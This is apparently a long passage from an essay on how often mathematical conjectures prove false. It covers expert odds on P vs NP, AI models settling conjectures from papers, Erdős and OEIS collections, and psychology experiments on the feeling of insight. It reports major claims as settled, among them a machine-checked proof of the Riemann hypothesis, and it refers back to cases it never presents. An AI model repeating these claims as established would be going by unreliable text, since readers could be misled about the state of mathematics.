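Most experts were right about Fermat's Last Theorem, the Poincaré conjecture, the Kakeya conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

The Poincaré conjecture states that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can be shrunk to a point, the space can be stretched and bent into a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers posted in 2002 and 2003. In a comment on Lipton's post, the topologist Dylan Thurston recalled that he had believed the conjecture very strongly before the proof, but that a counterexample would have shocked him less than a proof that P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He was looking back after the proof, but his comparison shows that two beliefs can differ in strength even if a poll would record them the same way.

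The Kakeya conjecture is that a set containing a unit-length needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the stronger local smoothing conjecture, which implies Kakeya in every dimension.

Belief in the Riemann hypothesis was never unanimous. John Littlewood, a leading number theorist of the twentieth century, thought it was false. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently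 written checkers had accepted the proof.

Mathematicians had evidence for these conjectures besides a failed search for exceptions. The heuristic count by Erdős and Ulam supported Fermat's theorem, the Poincaré conjecture followed from a much bolder conjecture about all three-dimensional spaces, and mathematicians had proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system. But they had also proved versions of the unit distance conjecture for other ways of measuring distance, so nobody could have told the true conjectures from the false ones just by checking whether a similar statement had a proof.

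### The physicists' count of curves

In 1991 physicists and mathematicians disagreed about a count of curves on the quintic threefold, a six-dimensional shape (three complex dimensions) formed by the solutions of a degree-five equation. String theorists study such shapes as possible forms for the hidden dimensions of space. Mathematicians wanted to know how many rational curves, the kind that simple formulas can trace out, of each degree lie on a typical quintic threefold. They knew that it contains 2,875 lines, which have degree one, and in 1986 Sheldon Katz had found 609,250 conics, which have degree two. The count became much harder with each further degree.

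Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes approached the problem from physics. String theorists had noticed that two different shapes, a "mirror pair", can lead to the same physical theory. A quantity that is hard to calculate on one shape should then equal one that is easier to calculate on the other. For the quintic, this meant they could count curves by calculating certain integrals on its mirror. The method produced the counts for every degree at once, but nobody had proved it valid. It gave the known values for degrees one and two, and 317,206,375 for degree three.

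Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were calculating the degree-three count using established methods and a computer. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure. When the two results came up at a meeting in Berkeley that year, many mathematicians took the difference as a sign that the physicists' reasoning was unsound. That summer Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their computer program. They announced in a message headed "Physics wins!" that the corrected program also gave 317,206,375.

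The physicists were right about the number, though they could not prove it. The mathematicians' method was sound, but their confidence in the answer also depended on a program with a bug. By Pólya's rules, the agreement was very strong evidence for mirror symmetry, because an unsound method would have almost no chance of producing the same nine-digit number. Alexander Givental, and separately Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau, proved the physicists' formula later in the 1990s.

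### The dispute over publishing speculation

Success of this kind raised the question of how mathematicians should treat results supported by good reasons but no proof. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, published an article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* about speculative work done ahead of proof, which they called "theoretical mathematics". They thought such work was valuable but dangerous when presented as finished, because later researchers can't tell which results to rely on, and whoever proves a result gets little credit if it has already been credited to someone else. Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to label speculation as such and leave a good share of the credit for those who prove it. As a warning, they cited the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose intuitive methods produced brilliant results at first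 and unreliable ones later.

They also criticized William Thurston, Dylan's father, for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to increase human understanding, and that written proofs are only one way to do this. Earlier in his career, he had proved a series of theorems about structures called foliations so quickly that other people left the field. He therefore focused on teaching others how to think about three-dimensional spaces. He argued that mathematicians are quite good at sensing where an argument is weak, though not very good at checking every formal step of a proof.

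Thurston's confidence was justified. Other mathematicians wrote out full proofs of the theorem, and Perelman proved Thurston's more general geometrization conjecture, thereby settling the Poincaré conjecture. But Thurston was one of the best geometers of the century, and the Italian geometers had also trusted their intuition, sometimes wrongly. Jaffe and Quinn's proposal does not depend on how often such intuition is right, because labels would show readers how much of a result is still a hunch and leave a record that someone could later score.

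### Odds that experts put in writing

The question with the best record of researchers' opinions is whether P equals NP. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers about it three times. The share who thought P and NP are different rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among those Gasarch classed as experts in 2019, it was 99 percent.

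These percentages are shares of respondents, not measures of how confident each respondent was. If every respondent were 60 percent sure that P and NP differ, the poll would show 100 percent agreement. The rise is also hard to interpret. The share who thought P = NP did not fall (it was 9, 9 and then 12 percent), so the rise came mainly from fewer people having no opinion.

In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson answered that P and NP differ, for roughly the same reasons he did not expect a 500-foot marmoset from Venus to devour him the next day. He could not say whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia. A commenter, Anup, objected that the only evidence was that people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. Aaronson replied that the belief also explains a great deal. For example, if P equaled NP, then NP would have to differ from a much larger class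 called EXP, and he saw no reason why NP should differ from EXP but not from P.

In 2018, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table of probabilities for major open problems, in which he gave P = NP a 20 percent chance. He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more, which amounts to claiming discrimination but not calibration. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, called the 20 percent figure nearly 20 points too high. He was even more surprised that Williams gave an 80 percent chance to NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean that certain very large problems have proofs of "no" answers about as short as their proofs of "yes" answers. The two estimates are at least consistent. P = NP implies NEXP = coNEXP, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first.

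| Who | Statement | Stated odds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | P = NP | 20% | Apparently open |
| Williams | NEXP = coNEXP | 80% | Apparently open |
| Williams | TC⁰ = NC¹ (two classes of shallow circuits have equal power) | 50% | Apparently open |
| Aaronson | A small extra factor in the time for multiplying whole numbers can be removed | 2 to 1 in favor | True |

We cannot calculate a Brier score for Williams's three estimates yet, because none of them has an outcome. Even a proof that P and NP differ would do little to settle his disagreement with Fortnow, because it would be only one outcome.

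Aaronson's odds on multiplication can be checked against an outcome. When a commenter asked about the extra factor, he first said that he had no good intuition, though the existing formula looked "a bit nasty" to be the final answer. When pressed, he offered 2 to 1 that someone could remove the factor. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven did so in 2019, which gives his forecast a squared error of 0.11. Judging by taste gave the right answer here, although it had probably misled people about matrix multiplication.

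Experts have also bet against each other and both been wrong. In the late 1980s, Alon and the number theorist Peter Sarnak bet on what share of large random regular graphs are Ramanujan graphs. A regular graph is a network in which every point has the same number of links, and a Ramanujan graph is a regular graph that is as well connected as possible by a certain measure. Alon bet on nearly all of them and Sarnak on hardly any. Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau eventually proved that the share is about 69 percent.

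### Believing that a proof is finished

Researchers can also be wrong about whether they have already proved something. Around 1637 Fermat wrote that he had a marvelous proof of his last theorem, but he almost certainly did not. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Both conjectures turned out to be true. The topologist John Stallings later described his own false proof of the Poincaré conjecture in print, to deter others from the same mistake. He wrote that excitement and an underlying fear of being wrong had kept him from seeing an obvious error for quite a while.

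Sometimes the statement is false as well. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990 that Carlos Simpson contradicted in 1998. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had already considered a similar objection and convinced himself that it did not apply. He remained sure of the theorem until 2013, when he realized that Simpson was right. The experience helped persuade him that mathematicians should check proofs by computer. A comment on Lipton's post describes another case, in which someone found a certain kind of polynomial with 16 different whole-number roots after a published proof that none could exist.

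Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Review by other people does not always catch the errors. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, told an online forum for Lean users that a committee of experts in India had endorsed one such proof after a long open review. The mathematician Patrick Massot replied that people had known about the error for years.

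On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a different one by Alessandro Masullo, a 940-page draft written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had spent months checking it. Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote that it was "so far looking good" and that he had great faith in Conrad's judgment. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. A Taiwanese news report, 羅 (2026), *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, reports that the chapter meant to reach the conclusion was only a placeholder and that Masullo himself considered the draft far from ready to submit.

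The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubted the work from the start (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). Around 2017 there were already rumors that Masullo claimed to have proved this and several other famous conjectures. Persiflage had never met Masullo and was relying on secondhand reports, but the reasoning makes sense. Very few people prove even one result of this size, so people with mistaken proofs claim several such results far more often than people with correct ones. Persiflage gave little weight to the AI models' objections, since the models often treat easily fixable errors as serious. Persiflage also accepted that these doubts about the proof could be wrong. In late November it was still unsettled whether the proof was correct.

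A record of failed claims doesn't rule out a later success. Louis de Branges had already announced proofs that did not hold up when he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture in 1984. Many mathematicians were slow to take him seriously, but the proof was correct. He later announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, but other mathematicians did not accept them.

These stories are also a biased sample, because mathematicians publish many ordinary proofs that hold up, and nobody writes about how confident their authors were. The stories do show that even an outstanding mathematician can remain very confident in their own proof after years of reflection and a direct counterargument.

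### How hard mathematicians look for counterexamples

Pak, who helped disprove the bunkbed conjecture, had argued in a 2020 essay, *What if they are all wrong?*, that mathematicians put too much effort into proving famous conjectures and too little into looking for counterexamples. Several of the cases above support him. Zeeman needed only hours once he tried to prove the opposite. Most work on Hirsch's conjecture went into proving upper bounds on the number of steps. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, but nobody found it for 87 years.

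Fortnow argued that people who doubt that P and NP differ pick out a few surprises and ignore the vast majority of theorems that went the way everyone expected, which is like expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. Lipton's list of wrong guesses has the same problem, and one entry was premature. In 2010 he included the Unique Games Conjecture because of the algorithm that Barak had co-authored. In 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra published a result that supported the conjecture, and a commenter on Fortnow's post went from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true".

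Fortnow also wrote that complexity theory had produced no surprise as big as its early ones since the early 1990s. The matrix multiplication result of 2026 weakens that argument, but the objection about selection still stands. A late counterexample also doesn't prove that people weren't looking for one, since they can be hard to find. The counterexample to Hirsch's conjecture has 43 dimensions, and the one to the unit distance conjecture needed number theory that few geometers would have thought to use.

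Fortnow's objection is about how often conjectures are false, and Pak's complaint is about how researchers spend their time, so both can be right. Suppose a mathematician is 80 percent sure of a conjecture, and a year of searching would find a counterexample half the time if one exists. The search has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it fails, the mathematician's confidence should rise to 89 percent. If a year of trying to prove the conjecture has less than a 10 percent chance of working, a year of looking for a counterexample is more likely to settle the question, even for someone who believes the conjecture.

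## Counting how often conjectures turn out false

To measure how often conjectures are false, someone has to choose a set without regard to how they will turn out, then settle enough of them to estimate the rate. Until late 2025 this was impractical, because most conjectures are minor and few people had time to work on them. AI models can now settle many of them for a few dollars each, and several groups have begun counting how many are false.

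### A random sample from recent papers

The closest thing to a fair sample of mathematicians' own hunches is in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. One AI model picked out those that a paper's authors were proposing themselves, and another removed any that looked already settled, which left 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures didn't count for more.

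Three OpenAI models worked on the sample in turn, without mathematical guidance from a human. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the ones left over, starting from the first model's notes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever remained. In each pass, the median attempt cost less than $2.

| Pass | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share false among those settled |
|---|---|---|---|
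| First | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| All three | 70 | 55 | 56% |

The other 75 conjectures stayed open. An earlier, much smaller trial on the same dataset, in March 2026, had given a result in the same direction. GPT-5.4 tried the 20 conjectures that another model had rated most tractable, and produced four claimed counterexamples and two claimed proofs.

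A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution reviewed it, and 84 percent of the solutions passed. No expert checked them. All the third-pass solutions passed, compared with between 80 and 85 percent of the earlier ones. If the earlier counterexamples passed at a rate of 80 percent, about 57 of the 200 conjectures, or 29 percent, are false as written. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 75 open conjectures must be false too.

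None of the papers gives a credence for its conjecture. But mathematicians who publish a statement as a conjecture normally think it more likely true than not, and many are much surer. If their average credence was 80 percent, we would expect about 40 of the 200 conjectures to be false. Taken literally, the conjectures did worse than that.

### Wrong ideas and wrong statements

Whether the authors' ideas were wrong as often as their statements depends on the kind of counterexample. Jenne and colleagues first asked how often an "off-the-shelf" example was enough, meaning one on a specialist's standard list of things to try. An AI reviewer judged that about 60 percent of the counterexamples from the first two passes were of this kind. The rest were made by modifying such examples in standard ways. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious choice.

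Many authors therefore can't have spent long looking for exceptions. Some conjectures in papers have resisted serious effort, but others are problems nobody has tried to solve. The proofs also suggest that some conjectures had received little effort. Nine of the proved conjectures had already been settled in a revised version of the paper or in a later paper by someone else, and others followed quickly from known results.

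The second question was how often a counterexample depended on careless wording in the conjecture. Some counterexamples were very simple, such as a network with a single point, or the trivial group, which has only one element. The first model had instructions to read each conjecture as its authors intended, but it sometimes described a counterexample as refuting the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested an amendment that would save it. The AI reviewer judged that for a significant portion of the counterexamples in the first two passes, the authors had plausibly meant to exclude the case but had not said so.

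A conjecture that fails only for a one-point network is false as written, but the idea behind it may still be right. If half of the 57 counterexamples were of this kind, the share of ideas shown to be wrong would fall from 29 percent to about 14 percent. The half is hypothetical, since working out what each author meant would take a specialist in the field.

Authors could also abuse the distinction between what a conjecture literally says and what they intended. An author can rescue almost any conjecture from a counterexample by adding a condition afterward, and a researcher who counts the repaired version as a success will almost never record a wrong hunch. It would be fairer to score the literal and intended statements separately, and to have someone who hasn't seen the counterexample write down the intended one.

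Writing conjectures in the proof language Lean brings out many of these problems because it forces people to state every condition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match what the mathematician meant. They distinguish three sources of error:

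- The original statement was correct and explicit, but the person or AI model translating it made a mistake.
- The original was correct but left out details that specialists take for granted.
- The original did not express what its author intended.

Only the third is clearly the author's mistake, and a failed translation is not evidence about the author's hunch. One of Paul Erdős's problems, number 978, is whether certain polynomials infinitely often take values that are not divisible by high powers. After several attempts to write it in Lean, contributors found that it needed extra conditions, and the wording of the original problem changed as a result.

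### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain a public database of them. Willems gives the totals for October 17, 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. Of 1,221 problems, contributors had marked 336 as proved, 139 as disproved and 101 as solved in some other way. The remaining 645 were unresolved. Of the 475 problems marked as proved or disproved, 29 percent were disproved.

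In September 2025 the database had 992 problems, and 35.5 percent were resolved. By October 2026, 47.2 percent were resolved. Contributors added 229 problems in the meantime, so the number of unresolved problems hardly changed, going from 640 to 645. Willems warns that the dates don't show which solutions involved AI. The earlier totals combine proofs with disproofs, so we can't tell from them whether the share of false statements has changed.

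Erdős posed many of the problems as questions, so the 29 percent doesn't measure how often he was wrong. "Disproved" may only mean that the answer was no, and the same result would have counted as a proof if he had asked the opposite question. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, includes an extreme case among the 68 difficult conjectures it takes from the database to test AI models. Three of the conjectures concern the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the set includes one conjecture for each. Assuming the question has a definite answer, two of the three are false whatever anyone believes.

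Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. Choosing them in advance avoids a problem that Tao had noted with most evidence about AI and mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Five models each made one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the others settled none. After further attempts, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, Astra had settled five, three true and two false.

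Five cases are too few for a percentage, but we can still learn something about Erdős's hunches from the two false ones. One dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set. Erdős conjectured that no such set could be much more compact, so the largest number would always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough n, the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

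The other is a question that Erdős asked with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi about coloring the points of an infinite network so that linked points always have different colors. They considered networks in which any n points need only two colors once a few links are removed. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly the number of removed links grew with n. Astra proved that three colors are always sufficient if that number grows slowly enough. In both cases the conjecture failed because the idea was wrong, not because it was carelessly worded.

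"Unresolved" can also mean that nobody had noticed a solution. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 was a question on a 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Google DeepMind reported 13 successes when it tried an AI system on 700 Erdős problems labeled open, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that some of those successes were solutions found in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, although a few, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous.

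### Conjectures about number sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a database of number sequences whose entries often include conjectures. Stephan (2004), in *Prove or Disprove. 100 Conjectures from the OEIS*, listed more than a hundred that he had checked numerically but could not prove. By October 2005, readers had proved most of them. At least one was false, and its first counterexample was at 48,862. A few others were true only after a small correction to the formula.

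*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on 492 conjectures from the same database. A team at Google DeepMind had used AI to choose the conjectures and write them in Lean. A model could settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random 100 with a limit of $200.

Adamczewski lists the 100 conjectures that cost the most to settle. Of these, 76 came out true and 24 false, a much lower share of false ones than among the conjectures from recent papers. One likely reason is that people who propose a pattern in a number sequence usually calculate many terms first, which removes the easy failures. The counterexamples that remain can be very large:

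- Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2018 that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a certain kind. This fails at 800,322,180.
- Thomas Ordowski conjectured in 2014 that if n is above 1 and divides 1 plus the sum of the greatest common divisors of n with each number from 1 to n, then n is prime. This fails at 23,492,890,653,051.

The collection is not typical of mathematics. Sun alone proposed 37 percent of the conjectures, and the AI model that chose them had instructions to leave out famous problems and prefer ones suited to automated proof.

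Some of the results are also wrong because of errors in the Lean statements. Adamczewski announced the work on a mailing list in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026). Antti Karttunen, who had proposed a conjecture about one sequence, replied that its supposed disproof, one of the 24, was "certainly false" because the AI had confused two other sequences. Another reader found a conjecture about positive integers that a model had "refuted" with the number 0.

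These errors can also make a conjecture look proved. One conjecture gives the largest number of regions that overlapping five-pointed stars can form, but its Lean version had that maximum built into a definition, so the proof was trivial. Adamczewski advised skepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5, because a difficult problem solved for so little has probably been mistranslated.

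### Conjectures written by AI

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, built a system of AI agents that writes conjectures, mostly from ideas in published papers. They gave 100 of its conjectures to a separate AI prover for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open, so 24 percent of the 46 it settled were false. Long and colleagues judged that 44 of the open conjectures were well stated but too hard for the prover, and that the other 10 had defects such as missing assumptions.

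This is well below the 56 percent for human authors in Jenne and colleagues' sample, but it doesn't show that AI has better hunches. Before releasing a conjecture, the system checks simple and extreme cases, and a separate agent that hasn't seen the supporting arguments tries to prove or refute it. Conjectures that fail are revised or thrown out. Many of the human authors apparently skipped such checks, since a standard example was enough to refute their conjectures. Different provers also tested the two sets of conjectures, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

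### Correcting for which conjectures get settled

All these percentages describe settled conjectures, which are not a random sample of all conjectures. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 conjectures are false and 850 are true. If mathematicians settle 20 percent of the false ones but only 10 percent of the true ones, they will find 30 counterexamples and 85 proofs. Then 26 percent of the settled conjectures are false, compared with 15 percent of all 1,000.

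If false conjectures are twice as likely to be settled as true ones, the odds of falsehood are twice as high among settled conjectures as among all conjectures, so the odds must be halved. If false conjectures are half as likely to be settled, the odds must be doubled. The table applies both corrections. It also includes a count from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers whose authors used AI. The review found 510 open problems that these papers reported as fully resolved, 329 of them true and 181 false.

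| Collection | False among settled | All, if false ones are twice as likely to be settled | All, if half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recent papers (Jenne and colleagues) | 56% | 39% | 72% |
| Papers using AI (*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*) | 35% | 22% | 52% |
| Erdős problems (Willems) | 29% | 17% | 45% |
| AI-written conjectures (Long and colleagues) | 24% | 14% | 39% |

False conjectures are likely to be settled first, mainly because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement, while a proof has to cover every case. In the sample from recent papers, the share of false conjectures among those settled fell from 60 percent in the first pass to 35 percent in the third. This fits the easy false conjectures being settled first, although the third pass settled only 17 conjectures and used a stronger model.

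Other falsehoods are very hard to find. A search that stopped at a trillion would have missed the counterexample to Ordowski's conjecture. Some false statements, such as a false conjecture that there are infinitely many primes of a certain kind, can't be disproved by any single number. Contributors to the Erdős database label only 25 of the 645 unresolved problems as "falsifiable", meaning that a finite counterexample could disprove them. Disproofs also come more slowly if, as Pak argued, mathematicians put most of their effort into proving famous conjectures.

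The direction of the bias therefore probably depends on the conjecture's age. In a set of new conjectures, routine counterexamples turn up quickly, so early counts overstate how many are false. An old conjecture has already survived the routine checks, so if it is false, its counterexample is probably large or strange. Such a conjecture may stay open as long as a true one that is hard to prove.

For a mathematician who wants a base rate, choosing the right collection of conjectures matters at least as much as this correction. A guess added at the end of a paper that nobody has tried to disprove belongs with the sample from recent papers, while a formula that has held for thousands of terms is more like the OEIS conjectures. Trying the standard examples first takes little effort and would bring many guesses in the first group closer to the second.

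### How long conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimated how long conjectures take to settle. It listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that a curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. On this curve, half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years, and an open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled in any given year, no matter how old it is.

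The estimate included conjectures that were still open, counting each as having lasted at least until 2020. Leaving them out would have made the typical time to resolve a conjecture look too short. But the estimate covered only conjectures that people remember, which Bergal warns could distort it in either direction. Very hard problems become famous because they are hard, while old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them.

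At the old rate, mathematicians would settle one of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures about every two and a half years. GPT-6 Astra settled five within months. Contributors to the Erdős database marked 177 existing problems as resolved between September 2025 and October 2026. At the old rate, they would have marked about four. The Erdős comparison is less fair because many of those problems were obscure and some already had solutions.

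The 117-year figure reflects a time when progress on a conjecture depended on a mathematician choosing to work on it. An AI model can now attempt hundreds of conjectures at once, so the wait depends partly on how much someone spends. In Adamczewski's tests on number sequences, each tenfold increase in spending settled roughly another 10 percent of the conjectures. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

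More spending does not settle every conjecture. Astra made 172 failed attempts at 56 of the 63 Erdős conjectures it has not settled, trying each of the 56 at least twice. The models' abilities are also changing too fast for anyone to fit a new half-life, so mathematicians no longer have a reliable historical rate for predicting when a conjecture will be settled.

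## Laboratory studies of the feeling of insight

Counts of false conjectures don't show whether the ideas that felt certain were right more often, because nobody recorded how certain the authors felt. A few mathematicians have described the feeling. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré recalled stepping onto a bus in the French town of Coutances and realizing that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check this, but he felt "a perfect certainty". He checked it when he got home, and it was right.

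Poincaré thought the feeling was usually correct. But he also wrote that "often this feeling deceives us without being any the less vivid", especially with ideas that came to him half asleep in bed, and that he discovered the mistake only when he tried to write out the proof. His more deliberate hunches could be wrong too. He spent the first fifteen days of his work on the new functions trying to prove that they could not exist. Jacques Hadamard, who published a book on mathematical invention in 1945, once found a long-sought solution just as a noise woke him. He too thought such certainty was generally justified but sometimes mistaken.

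Neither of them counted their insights, and people tend to retell the ones that worked. Psychologists can count both the right and the wrong ones by giving people puzzles with known answers. After each answer, they ask whether it came as an insight, or "Aha moment", meaning that it arrived suddenly and seemed obviously right.

### Sudden answers to short puzzles

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with timed puzzles. In one, described in Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*, 38 participants looked for a word that forms a compound with each of three others, such as "apple" for "crab", "pine" and "sauce". In another, participants named the object in a scrambled picture. They had about 15 seconds per puzzle, and then reported whether they had reached the answer through insight or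 step-by-step analysis. In all four experiments, answers reached through insight were correct more often than those reached through analysis.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same pattern in a larger sample. About 430 people solved three-word puzzles and two other types, TriBond and LocBond, whose answers must also satisfy several clues at once. The last column of the table shows the odds that an insight was right divided by the odds that an analytic answer was right.

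| Task | Insights correct | Analytic answers correct | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word puzzles (Salvi and colleagues) | 94% | 78% | 4.4 |
| Scrambled pictures (Salvi and colleagues) | 78% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Three-word puzzles (larger sample) | 63% | 38% | 2.9 |
| TriBond (larger sample) | 38% | 19% | 2.6 |
| LocBond (larger sample) | 63% | 34% | 3.4 |

Insights were correct more often than analytic answers on every task, but their accuracy ranged from 38 to 94 percent. In the larger sample, an insight about a TriBond puzzle was no more reliable than an analytic answer to a three-word puzzle. Judging how likely an insight is to be right therefore requires knowing how hard the problem was.

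Some of insight's advantage over analysis probably comes from guessing. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 34 percent of the answers given to word puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 percent of earlier ones. For the pictures, 72 percent of the late answers were wrong. Most of the late mistakes came from people using analysis. Salvi and colleagues think an insight arrives either complete or not at all, so people waiting for one tend to run out of time, while people working step by step have a partial answer to guess from. If so, the experiments partly compared finished thinking with unfinished thinking. A researcher who has spent a month working through an argument is in a better position than a student guessing with two seconds left.

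### Wrong answers that feel like insights

On harder problems, many Aha moments come with wrong answers. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students short videos of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. The students proposed 1,778 solutions, and 37 percent were correct. They rated the strength of each Aha moment from 0 to 100, without finding out whether they were right.

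Correct solutions had an average Aha rating of 67, and wrong ones 52. But 417 of the wrong solutions, or 37 percent, were rated above the average for correct ones. If half of the 654 correct solutions were also above that average, that would be 327. In that case, a strong Aha moment was more likely to accompany a wrong solution than a correct one, even though the ratings carried some information about correctness.

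Danek and Wiley also describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe, in which people repeatedly rated how close they felt to a solution. The ratings jumped suddenly before 76 percent of the correct solutions and 52 percent of the incorrect ones. A sudden jump therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, enough to raise the probability that a solution is correct from 50 percent to 59 percent.

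Psychologists can also produce false insights on purpose. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people studied words on a common theme and then solved anagrams. Some anagrams looked like another word on the theme but spelled something else. People had false insights on 35 to 39 percent of these, compared with 6 to 9 percent of the other anagrams. The method worked only when the anagram both fitted the theme and looked like the wrong word. False insights felt weaker on average than true ones, as they had with the magic tricks.

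In a later experiment, reported in *The illusion of insight* (2023), participants who received detailed warnings about the trick had fewer false insights but still had some.

### Aha moments that come from something else

An Aha moment about one thing can also make people more confident about another. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues asked 300 people to judge whether factual claims were true. Some claims contained one scrambled word, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals", which participants had to unscramble first. Solving an anagram is no evidence that the claim is true, but participants gave higher truth ratings to claims whose anagrams they had solved, even if the claims were false. The effect was especially strong when solving the anagram gave them an Aha moment (0.63 standard deviations).

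The effect also appeared with broad beliefs that are hard to test, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports an experiment and a direct replication with 3,000 participants in total. Again, the statements seemed truest to people who had just had an Aha moment about an anagram. *Aha! moments give a "ring of truth" to completely unrelated statements* (Warren, 2022) describes a follow-up with 1,564 people, which found no such effect when the statement appeared 10 seconds after the anagram. However, the difference between the immediate and delayed conditions was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence that timing matters.

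The experimenters controlled who saw an anagram, but not who had an Aha moment. The missing word may be easier to guess when a claim already seems plausible, so some of the extra effect attributed to Aha moments could come from plausibility causing them. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between claims with and without anagrams.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) proposed that people use the feeling of insight as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. An idea that fits well with what a person already knows tends to come to mind easily, and this ease produces both the Aha moment and confidence in the idea. If the person's knowledge is sound, ideas that come easily will usually be right. But an idea can also come easily for other reasons, such as the person having just read a list of related words. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*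 reports that people solving picture puzzles were more confident in both right and wrong answers when the Aha moment was stronger, which fits this account.

People can have Aha moments even when there is nothing to solve. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues, 2026), students who listed fruits, countries or green things reported Aha moments as strong as those they had on word puzzles.

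Poincaré noticed that his false ideas would almost always have been elegant if they had been true, so elegance may cause some false insights in mathematics. Elegance is more relevant than an anagram, since mathematicians use it as a guide to what is true, but it can produce the feeling of insight whether or not the idea is correct.

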